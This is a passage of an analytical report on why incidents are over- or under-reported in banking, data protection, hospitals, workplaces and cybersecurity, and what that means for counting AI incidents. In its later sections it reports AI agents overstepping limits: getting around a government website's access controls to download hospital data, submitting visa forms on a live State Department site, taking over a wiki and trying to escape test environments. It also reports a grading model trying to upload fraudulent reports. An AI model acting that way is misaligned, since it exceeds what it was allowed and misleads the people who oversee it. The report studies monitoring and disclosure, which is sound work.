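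Later events fit the penalty explanation better than the cultural one. Dutch enforcement became much harsher, and in 2018 the bank ING paid €775 million to settle a criminal case over its money-laundering controls. The Dutch central bank, DNB, later found that banks' reports of unusual transactions had "risen sharply". Dutch ministers, quoted by the trade publication Vixio, said that intervention had led to "an overreaction" among both banks and supervisors, at the expense of ordinary customers.

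### American reports today

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The agency imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties that year in only three cases.

Investigators do use the reports. Authorized users searched FinCEN's data, which includes other kinds of filing, more than 63 million times in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched it in 94% of their cases. But only 11.7% of the investigations they opened that year started from a filing, usually a suspicious activity report. Investigators therefore use the reports far more often to look into people they already suspect than to find new suspects.

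This shows a limit of Takáts's model, in which a report works only as an alarm. An agency that can search its files loses less from a weak report, because nobody has to read it until the customer's name comes up in an investigation. Over-reporting does more harm when the authority needs to act quickly on new reports.

FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, regulators would generally take major action against a bank with an established program only for "significant or systemic failures", and the proposal accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. This is close to Takáts's advice, since it would lower the expected penalty for an isolated miss. However, the consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal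 doesn't revise the requirements for suspicious activity reports. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

### Data breaches in Europe

European data-protection law creates a similar incentive. Since May 2018, organizations have had 72 hours to tell their regulator about a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hospital that emails one patient's letter to another must decide within three days whether the risk is small enough not to report.

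Within four months the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was complaining of over-reporting. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said in September 2018 that its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. He thought some organizations reported to manage their perceived risk, or because they believed they had to report everything. The phone line partly remedied the problem, because a short conversation gave the regulator details that a yes-or-no report leaves out.

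The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys European regulators each year, counted an average of 363 notifications a day in the year to January 2025 and 443 a day in the following year. Those totals can't show how much of the increase came from defensive reporting, because the number of attacks may also have grown.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organizations notify regulators only of breaches likely to create a high risk to people, and that they have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI amendments that postponed the high-risk duties, so adopting those amendments didn't change the breach rules. A higher threshold would remove many trivial notifications, but organizations would still have to judge which risks are high. The extra day might help more with doubtful cases, since some organizations report early only because they don't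 yet know how bad the breach is.

### Cyberattacks and American investors

Companies have over-reported cyberattacks to investors under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. Since December 2023, the rule has required large listed companies to disclose a material incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important company news, within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

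Some companies have reported incidents before deciding whether they were material. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each disclosed that state-backed hackers had got into staff email. Both filed under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, which is for material cybersecurity incidents, while saying they had not determined that the incident was likely to have a material effect on their finances. Filing early protects a company from the accusation that it delayed, but investors who see a filing under Item 1.05 will reasonably assume that the incident is material.

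On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the commission's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to disclose incidents that were immaterial, or whose materiality they had not yet determined, under a different heading instead, such as Item 8.01, which covers other events that a company chooses to announce. He worried that investors would no longer be able to tell serious incidents from minor ones, the same problem as in Takáts's model. Many companies then moved their early disclosures to Item 8.01.

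Investors learn more from two headings than from one, and the change did not require lower fines or a fee. However, a company can announce an incident under Item 8.01, attract little attention and then be slow to decide that the incident was material after all.

A filing may also contain little information. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed disclosures from roughly the rule's first year and found that fewer than 10% described the incident's material impact. Companies often don't know the impact within four days, and they have the same fear of lawsuits that keeps investigators' reports short. The commission has punished vagueness in some older disclosures, fining four companies a total of about $7 million in October 2024 for playing down how the 2020 SolarWinds hack had affected them.

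In May 2025 five banking associations asked the commission to repeal Item 1.05, arguing among other things that early disclosure confuses investors and gives extortionists leverage. Companies still had to meet the four-day deadline in 2026, according to Merken and Scarcella.

### Would AI developers over-report?

Under today's state AI laws, underreporting is a more likely problem than over-reporting. The reporting thresholds are narrow, and developers report their own failures, so the collateral cost works like a large reporting fee. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has an event with only a 5% chance of being legally reportable. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, the expected fine for not reporting is $10,000. Larkfield will report to be safe only if reporting costs less than that, which is unlikely if customers or plaintiffs might learn of the report.

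That could change if legislators broaden the thresholds, raise the fines and keep reports confidential. Each step is a sensible response to underreporting, but together they would put a developer in much the same position as a bank. Even a few developers could file a very large number of reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* shows that ten filers produced about 45% of that year's suspicious activity reports, or roughly two million.

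Automated monitoring could produce even more reports. If Larkfield's agents completed a million tasks a day and tried to get around a control in one of every 10,000, a monitor that was right 99% of the time would flag 99 of the 100 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless tasks. Only 1% of its alerts would be real. If Larkfield forwarded every alert, it would send the state about 3.7 million reports a year, more than three-quarters of the number the whole American financial system sends FinCEN. Software could write them for almost nothing, and in Takáts's model cheap reports are the hardest to discourage, whatever the fine.

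The authority could use software to sort the reports, as Italy's intelligence unit eventually did. The software would need more than the developer's own severity score, because Italian banks' scores rose after inspections. Facts that the developer can't easily distort would be more useful, such as whether the agent reached an outside system and whether anyone had to shut the agent down.

Because there are so few developers, a regulator could also talk to each one about doubtful cases before it files, which FinCEN can't do with thousands of banks. A reporting fee would be a mistake while developers have so many other reasons to stay silent. The idea in FinCEN's proposal is more promising. A state could save its heaviest penalties for developers that don't maintain a sound process for finding and sorting incidents, and treat isolated misjudgments more leniently. Larkfield would then have less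 reason to forward all 10,000 alerts, but it would still have to look for the 99 that matter.

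## How much goes unreported

Underreporting is harder to measure than overreporting because the agency has no record of incidents that nobody reported, and the company may not have one either. To estimate how many incidents go unreported, researchers need information that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report.

### Counting incidents nobody reported

The simplest method is to take an independent record, pick out the events that met the reporting threshold and check how many the authority heard about. Medical charts, insurance claims, news stories and victims' accounts can serve as the record, but all have gaps. A chart contains only what clinicians wrote down, and an injured worker may never file a claim. Victims may not know what harmed them. The clinics that shared a server with Larkfield's agent, for example, would know that their booking system had slowed down but wouldn't know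 why.

Another method compares two incomplete lists. Suppose that a state receives 40 incident reports in a year and journalists separately find 30 incidents, 16 of which are also among the state's reports. The state has heard about 16 of the journalists' 30 incidents, or 53%. If it has heard about the same share of all incidents, the total is 40 divided by 0.53, or 75. In general, the estimated total is

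N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two lists together contain 54 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 21 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Conspicuous incidents often break this assumption because they tend to appear on both. Suppose there are 40 conspicuous incidents, of which companies report 75% and journalists find 50%, and 100 obscure ones, of which companies report 10% and journalists find 10%. The lists again contain 40 and 30 incidents, with 16 in common, but the true total is 140. The state therefore receives reports of about 29% of incidents, not 53%. The estimated total can also be too high, for example if journalists concentrate on companies they suspect of hiding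 something.

### Harm that hospital staff didn't think to report

Some of the best measurements come from American hospitals, where charts often show that a patient was harmed even if nobody filed a report. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Reviewers first searched the patients' records for warning signs, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then studied 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

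The inspector general described each event to the hospital involved and asked whether the event was in its incident reporting system. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had records of 40 (14%). Staff were no more likely to report serious harm, and had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

Hospital administrators gave their view of why staff hadn't reported the rest.

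| Administrators' explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| No obvious error had caused the harm | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The harm was small or staff had put it right | 11% |
| The event wasn't on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| Such events happen often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
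| Staff didn't see it as reportable, no reason given | 2% |
| Staff usually report such events but didn't this time | 25% |

For the last group, administrators suspected that staff either lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. The only events that staff clearly had no chance to notice were the 5% whose symptoms appeared after discharge. In most of the other cases, staff probably saw the patient's condition but didn't think of it as an incident. They reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, while an infection develops over days and can look like an ordinary risk of treatment.

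These explanations are secondhand, and administrators may find it easier to say that staff were confused than afraid. HHS OIG has elsewhere listed fear of punishment as a possible reason staff don't report events. The 14% may also be too low, because some hospitals may have withheld reports from the inspectors over liability concerns. Nor does it measure how often hospitals broke the law, because Medicare required them to track harm but didn't say which events had to go into an incident reporting system, and many of the events involved no mistake.

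The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to hospitals' narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events and that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for 18% it wasn't the hospital's standard practice to record them.

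That leaves 35% that hospitals definitely captured, compared with 14% a decade earlier. But the later study also counted harm found in other ways, and hospitals had found most of the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. Hospitals may have become better at looking for harm without their staff becoming any more likely to report it.

### Events the organization already knew about

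Both hospital studies mainly measured what reached the hospitals' own systems. An authority can receive even fewer reports. State rules covered 35 of the 293 events in the first study, and hospitals reported three events to a state. Most of the unreported events weren't in the hospitals' own systems either, so HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* concluded that hospitals more often failed to identify events than neglected to report known ones.

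Hospitals also fail to report some events they know about. HHS OIG's later study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that 15 of the 94 events hospitals had captured were legally reportable to a state or under Medicare rules, and that hospitals had reported five of them. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. If hospitals capture reportable events at the same 35% rate as other events, they report roughly 12% of all reportable events to the authorities. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 15 cases, and the inspector general counted an event as unreported if the hospital didn't know whether it had filed a report.

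Confusion over the rules probably contributed to underreporting. One hospital didn't report an intestinal infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspector general's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. This could have been an honest mistake, but it also spared the hospital from filing a report, and the record can't show whether that influenced the staff.

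Even injuries as obvious as amputations can go unreported. Since 2015, American employers have had 24 hours to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) if a worker loses a limb, a finger or an eye, or has to stay in hospital. Massachusetts health officials searched workers' compensation claims for amputations and found that employers had reported only 38 of the 120 most serious cases, or 32%, according to *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018), from the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General. Each of these injuries already had an insurance claim, so secrecy is not an obvious explanation.

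The best-known national figure, that employers fail to report "perhaps 50 percent or more" of severe injuries, appears in the same audit but comes from a 2016 evaluation by David Michaels, who then ran OSHA. Michaels relied partly on compensation claims and gave two main reasons for the underreporting. Many small and medium-sized employers didn't know about the new rule, and others expected few consequences if they didn't report. The second group's decision was based on weak enforcement rather than fear of lawsuits. From 2016, the standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury was $5,000. In 17 of the 21 late reports that the auditors sampled, OSHA should have imposed a penalty but didn't.

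Other obvious injuries also go unreported. A 2025 HHS OIG study, listed in the office's *Adverse Events*, found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that seriously injured a resident and led to a hospital stay.

### Missing dates and late reports

A company may also fail to report because of how it stores its data. Carmakers in the United States must send NHTSA quarterly information about claims that someone died or was injured. Between 2003 and 2014, Honda left out 1,729 such claims (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2015). It reported 1,144 (Latin Post, *Honda Recall 2014*, 2014), so NHTSA received about 40% of the claims it should have.

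In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda acknowledged several causes of its underreporting. Staff had failed to enter arrival dates for some written claims, and the reporting software skipped claims without one. Coding problems excluded other claims. Honda had also interpreted "notice" of a death or injury narrowly, leaving out certain documents from third parties.

Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, said it "strains credulity" that a sophisticated company could make so many errors. Even if every error was innocent at first, Honda had a warning in 2011, when an employee noticed a mismatch in the figures. NHTSA's *Honda EWR Reporting* (2014) records that the omissions continued until 2014 and that the agency opened its inquiry that October, after receiving information about unreported airbag incidents. A fault that suppresses reports can last a long time because the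 company loses nothing by it and the agency doesn't see it, whereas somebody would probably have complained within months if the software had sent every claim twice.

Honda paid $35 million, the legal maximum, for leaving out the death and injury claims, which came to about $20,000 per claim. It paid another $35 million for leaving out warranty claims and similar information.

Medical-device makers have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, injuries and certain malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million initial reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 13,587 were of deaths, according to Physician's Weekly (2025). According to MedTech Dive, 71% of reports arrived on time, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, 9.1% took longer, and the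 other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, counts more than a million late or undated reports, though some of the undated ones may have been on time. About 16% of the reports with usable dates were late. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests problems at particular companies, whether backlogs, poor procedures or deliberate delay.

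The study can't be used to estimate how many events manufacturers never reported, because it covers only reports that eventually arrived. But an agency trying to spot a dangerous device early gets little more help from a report that is six months late than from no report.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

To identify concealment, researchers need to know that a company was aware of an incident and said nothing. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines attacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies often reveal afterward when they first learned of an attack, so the study counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. A company may need two days to understand what happened, but the results were similar with cutoffs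 of 14, 21 and 30 days.

Of 276 attacks, companies had disclosed 143 and withheld 47. In the remaining 86 cases, the company treated the attack as immaterial after it came to light. Investors reacted much more strongly to the withheld attacks.

| | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average change in share price around the announcement or discovery | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Average change over about a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
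| Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |

Amir and colleagues infer that companies withhold the worse attacks. The price falls alone don't prove this, because investors may also be punishing the company for hiding the attack. The severity index avoids that problem because it depends on facts such as the type of data and the number of records stolen, but the difference in severity is modest and only weakly significant.

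They also estimate how suspicious investors have to be before a company will disclose. In the model they use, investors who hear nothing lower the share price by the probability that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from a hidden attack. A manager discloses an attack only if the loss from disclosing it is smaller than this discount. If disclosed losses are spread evenly from zero up to the largest loss that a manager would disclose, that largest loss is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing by the average fall for withheld attacks gives the probability:

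2 × 0.72 / 3.56 = 40%

So managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. This figure is not the share of attacks that companies hide, and the 47 withheld cases can't be used to estimate that share because they include only attacks that outsiders eventually found. The 40% is rough, since the fall after disclosed attacks is too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

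Nobody knows how representative the 47 attacks are of those that stayed secret. Companies had to disclose only material attacks, so they may have withheld some of them legally.

### How much fear of liability can explain

In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of their study, Amir, Levi and Livne suggest that litigation is probably the real reason companies stay silent. But only 9% of the withheld attacks were on companies in high-tech industries, which they treat as having a high risk of lawsuits, compared with 22% of the disclosed attacks. They reason that a company likely to be sued has more to lose if it is caught hiding an attack. High-tech companies may also be better at detecting attacks and repairing the damage quickly.

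The hospital figures give a rough limit on what legal protection could achieve. If protection had persuaded staff to report every event of a kind they usually report, the capture rate in the first study would have risen from 14% to 38%. Staff still wouldn't have reported the other 62%, because they didn't think those events called for a report. Legal protection also wouldn't have helped an employer that had never heard of OSHA's rule, or fixed the Honda software that left out claims without dates.

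Incentives can also contribute to ignorance and bad data. A company that would rather not report has less reason to train its staff, write a broad definition of harm or check its database for gaps. If lowering liability made companies more willing to do these things, it could recover some of the 62% as well, though none of these studies can show how much.

### Why AI has no total to compare with

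California's public count of reports, the first under any of the state AI laws, can't appear before January 2027. The European Commission has confirmed that it has heard from OpenAI, but that doesn't show how many other reports have arrived. In many countries there may be few reports to count. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries as of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

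Even a complete count of reports wouldn't show how many incidents went unreported. AI has no equivalent of the independent chart review, because developers control the logs. Changing definitions also make underreporting harder to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adapting thresholds as the technology changes. That is sensible, but a kind of event that no law covers this year could count as unreported next year.

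Even if developers opened their logs to outside reviewers, a random sample could easily miss rare attempts to get around a control. The hospital study could work with 780 patients because medical care had harmed about 27% of them. But if an agent makes such an attempt in one task out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewers would need software to pick out suspicious tasks first, and their total would leave out any attempts the software missed.

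Comparing two lists would be easier, since researchers and affected companies already find some incidents themselves. But the counts would be tiny. If a state had six reports and outsiders had found five incidents, an overlap of three would imply a total of 10 incidents, while an overlap of one would imply 30. One disagreement about whether two descriptions referred to the same event could change the estimate considerably.

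The lists probably wouldn't be independent either. When outsiders discover an incident and prompt the developer to report it, as Hugging Face's announcement may have prompted OpenAI, the incident goes onto both lists and the estimated total comes out too low. If developers reported only what outsiders had already found, the estimated total would equal the number of incidents on the outsiders' list, leaving an estimate of zero hidden incidents.

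## Why a higher incident count can mean better safety

Once reports arrive, it is tempting to compare companies by how many they file. But the number of reports depends on how well a company looks for incidents and how willing it is to report them, as well as on how safe it is:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

Suppose that Larkfield has a competitor, also invented, called Brackwater. If near misses count as incidents, their year might look like this:

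| | Larkfield | Brackwater |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Share of those reported | 75% | 20% |
| Reports | 60 | 18 |

Brackwater has three times as many incidents as Larkfield but files less than a third as many reports, because Larkfield reports 60% of its incidents (0.8 × 0.75) and Brackwater only 6%. Ranking the two companies by number of reports would give the right order only if Brackwater reported more than 20% of its incidents.

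A single company's count can mislead in the same way over time. If Larkfield had 150 incidents the year before, detected 40% of them and reported 75% of those, it filed 45 reports. Its reports have since risen by a third even though its incidents have fallen by a third.

A truthful count does set a minimum. If Larkfield truthfully reports 60 incidents, it had at least 60, but Brackwater may have had far more than the 18 it reported. A long list of serious incidents is therefore bad news however candid the company is, while a short list is good news only if other evidence shows that the company looks for incidents and reports what it finds.

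### Edmondson's hospital units

The best-known evidence for this comes from Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of drug errors in eight randomly selected units at two urban teaching hospitals. Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. For six months, trained medical investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also sent a survey about the units and their managers to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

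The better-led units had more recorded errors. Across the eight units, the error rate correlated at 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and at 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the units ranked in exactly the same order on both measures.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. The correlations between errors and coaching support her conclusion. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, but for errors that also appeared in the charts it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If good managers caused errors, the link should have appeared in the charts too. Harmful drug reactions that nobody could have prevented were not linked to leadership, though they probably would have been if the well-led units had treated sicker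 patients or given more drugs.

A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each unit, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

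Eight units is a very small sample, though. The survey's measure of willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. The gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could also be chance. Edmondson accepts that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators heard about. Her study gives a good reason to distrust the counts, but it doesn't show that the open units were safer.

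### Larger tests in England

A much bigger sample comes from English hospitals, whose staff have reported patient safety incidents, including near misses, to a national database since 2003. In *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) analyzed 18 months of reports from all the country's acute hospitals. Hospitals that reported more incidents had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims. Falls also made up a smaller share of their reports. Since falls are hard to overlook, these hospitals were probably reporting other kinds of incident that their peers missed. But reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates.

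Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, repeated the exercise when the database was much larger. Acute hospitals sent 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and by 2013 they were sending more than a million a year. This increase does not mean that English hospitals had become that much more dangerous.

The researchers expected better hospitals to report more, but mostly found no such link. In 2011, reports per 100 admissions had a correlation of −0.01 with a hospital's mortality and 0.09 with patients' ratings of their care, and neither was significant. Hospital size and overall staffing made no significant difference. The study's summary links more reporting to fewer negligence claims, but the correlation with claims per bed in its tables is −0.15 and not significant.

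Reporting rates were higher at hospitals where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (correlation 0.26) or told them what had changed as a result (0.20), and lower where staff said it punished those involved (−0.18). Rates were also higher where more staff said they had reported an incident in the past month, but not where more staff had seen one. This pattern fits Edmondson's explanation, but the correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between hospitals.

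Reporting may still make patients safer even though reporting rates showed no link with mortality. Howell and colleagues cite research showing that the mortality measure they used is only weakly related to avoidable deaths, so a hospital could prevent many injuries without improving its score. They conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. They also cite a chart review in which routine reports captured only about 5% of harmful errors. At such low levels, small differences in candor can greatly change how safe a hospital looks. A hospital that captures 8% of its errors will look twice as dangerous as an equally safe one that captures 4%.

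England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, has treated a low reporting rate as a potential concern, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. A low rate is a sensible reason to ask a hospital questions, but the evidence doesn't support concluding that a hospital with a high rate must be safe.

### When a high count does mean danger

If a company's incident count doubles while its monitoring and reporting rules stay the same, the company has probably become more dangerous. Usually, though, its monitoring or reporting has changed too, so a regulator needs more than the total to judge its safety.

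Incident counts are more useful when they show how serious the incidents were. Suppose a tenth of the incidents at both Larkfield and Brackwater harmed someone, which makes 10 at Larkfield and 30 at Brackwater. Larkfield reports 6 of its 10, along with 54 near misses. Brackwater reports only 4 near misses, but it reports 14 of its 30 harmful incidents because injured people complain and are hard to ignore. Brackwater still has far fewer reports in total, but more than twice as many reports of harm.

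The English data give this approach some support. In the analysis by Howell and colleagues, hospitals with more doctors per bed filed fewer reports of harm, but not significantly fewer reports overall. Hospitals that faced more negligence claims per bed filed more reports of harm. Reports of harm may therefore reflect actual harm better than the total does, though staff may also be more careful to record an injury when they expect the patient to sue. The method works poorly where serious harm is as easy to miss as minor harm, as it was in the American hospitals whose charts federal inspectors reviewed.

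The ratio of near misses to harm is another clue. English acute hospitals filed about 2.5 no-harm reports for every report of harm in 2011. Mersey and West Lancashire Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust, asked about its reports for late 2022 and early 2023, gave a ratio of 4.56 to 1. Its staff were filing about 1,640 reports a month at the time. A high ratio is encouraging if it comes from staff reporting close calls. But the person filing the report chooses the severity, so a hospital could also raise its ratio by classifying minor injuries as harmless or by reporting hundreds of trivial events.

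Measurements that don't depend on anyone filing a report are harder to distort. *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data* (Raleigh, Cooper and colleagues, 2008) used routine hospital records to count nine kinds of safety event. For eight of the nine, patients who had the event stayed in hospital longer than similar patients who hadn't, which suggests the indicators were picking up real harm. If a hospital's incident reports rise while indicators like these stay flat, the rise is more likely to come from better reporting than from more harm.

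Finally, a busy company has more chances for something to go wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts of AI incidents mix together the underlying risk, the amount of use and the likelihood that an incident is reported. The amount of use is rarely known, but for self-driving cars California has records of miles driven as well as mandatory collision reports.

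If Larkfield's agents work 50 million hours a year and Brackwater's work 5 million, Larkfield reports 1.2 incidents per million hours and Brackwater reports 3.6. These rates correctly rank Brackwater as riskier, but the true rates are 2 and 60, so a thirtyfold difference in risk looks like a threefold one. Dividing by hours corrects for differences in use, but not for differences in detection or candor.

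### OpenAI's 19 cases

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page it set up after the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of the events dated from May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest entries all described events from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. Much of the list's growth that autumn therefore came from OpenAI finding and publishing old incidents, so the growth is weak evidence that its agents were behaving worse.

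The low count since June doesn't show that they have behaved better either. When incidents take two or three months to find, the most recent months always seem to have few. The latest case on the page, in which a model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. That might be a sign of faster detection, but a list published in mid-October can only include October incidents that OpenAI found quickly.

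In response to the incidents, OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should prevent many similar incidents. It has also extended monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should reveal more of those that still occur. If the page lists 30 new cases next year, readers won't be able to tell from the total which change had the greater effect.

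The severity of the cases is more informative than their number. OpenAI marked two of the four newest as "critical". In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. The episode is still worrying, even though candor about it is welcome.

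OpenAI also decides what goes on the list. Its disclosure framework, which began with six cases in September, covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Engadget reports in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI had earlier chosen not to publicize its agents' takeover of a German wiki because the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". If a company leaves out incidents that resemble earlier ones, its list counts kinds of failure rather than incidents, and its most common failure could appear only once.

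Outsiders have provided a partial check. In September, researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026). Those 12 can't simply be added to the 19, because one case may involve several websites. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that these events seem to fall outside the American reporting laws. That leaves OpenAI largely free to decide what share of them it reports.

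### Anthropic's visa forms

The number of incidents in Anthropic's disclosures depends on how they are counted. The model that filed visa applications was meant to complete a practice form, but when the form didn't load, it went to the State Department's live website. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. One could reasonably count this as 20 incidents, one for each application, or as one incident with a single cause.

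Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) avoids the problem by sorting events into four categories of behavior, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and that the behavior was much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. There were only four of those incidents, so ranking by number of actions would put 20 unprocessed forms above them.

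Anthropic's search for the cybersecurity incidents also shows that a count depends on where a company looks. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the review had missed some runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four.

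Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The rate appears to fall more than 2,500-fold because the second search included a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, not because Claude had become safer. BTW Media argues that even the first figure isn't a usable rate, because some runs gave the model more opportunity to do harm than others. A sensible denominator would include only runs in which the model could have reached an outside system.

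Anthropic has since changed its monitoring as well. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. If it works, some events that would have been incidents will become near misses. The recorded total could rise even as fewer outsiders are affected.

### What rankings would reward

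METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published safety reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR included every incident in the public documents it searched that the company had described in enough detail, so a developer could have lowered its count by writing less. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. It scores each case for how far the agent overstepped its task and how hard it tried to hide this, and these scores are a better basis for comparison than the total.

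If customers or regulators ranked developers by count, Larkfield would look worse than Brackwater and would want to catch up. To get down to 18 reports honestly, it would have to cut its incidents from 100 to 30. But it could also keep all 100 and report only 22.5% of those it detects, instead of 75%. Or it could keep its reporting rate and let its detection rate fall from 80% to 24%, which would save money on monitoring. A ranking by count therefore rewards companies for detecting or disclosing fewer incidents, even if they are no safer.

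Public reactions can have a similar effect without a formal ranking. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa forms. The White House task force responded that it would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. The complaint about delay was fair, since the first form dated from May and the department heard about it in October. But other developers could see that a company that came forward was publicly rebuked, and Curi and colleagues note that the task force didn't make clear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose.

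Publishing its failures does not by itself make a company trustworthy. If Larkfield had 1,000 incidents and reported the same share as before, it would publish 600, and it would be dangerous despite its candor. To judge its safety, an outsider would need to know how many hours its agents worked, how much of that work it monitored and how long each incident took to find. It would also help to know who found each incident first. If outsiders were the first to notice 2 of Larkfield's 60 reported incidents but 9 of Brackwater's 18, Brackwater's shorter list would look much less reassuring.

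## Immunity, confidentiality and other protections for those who report

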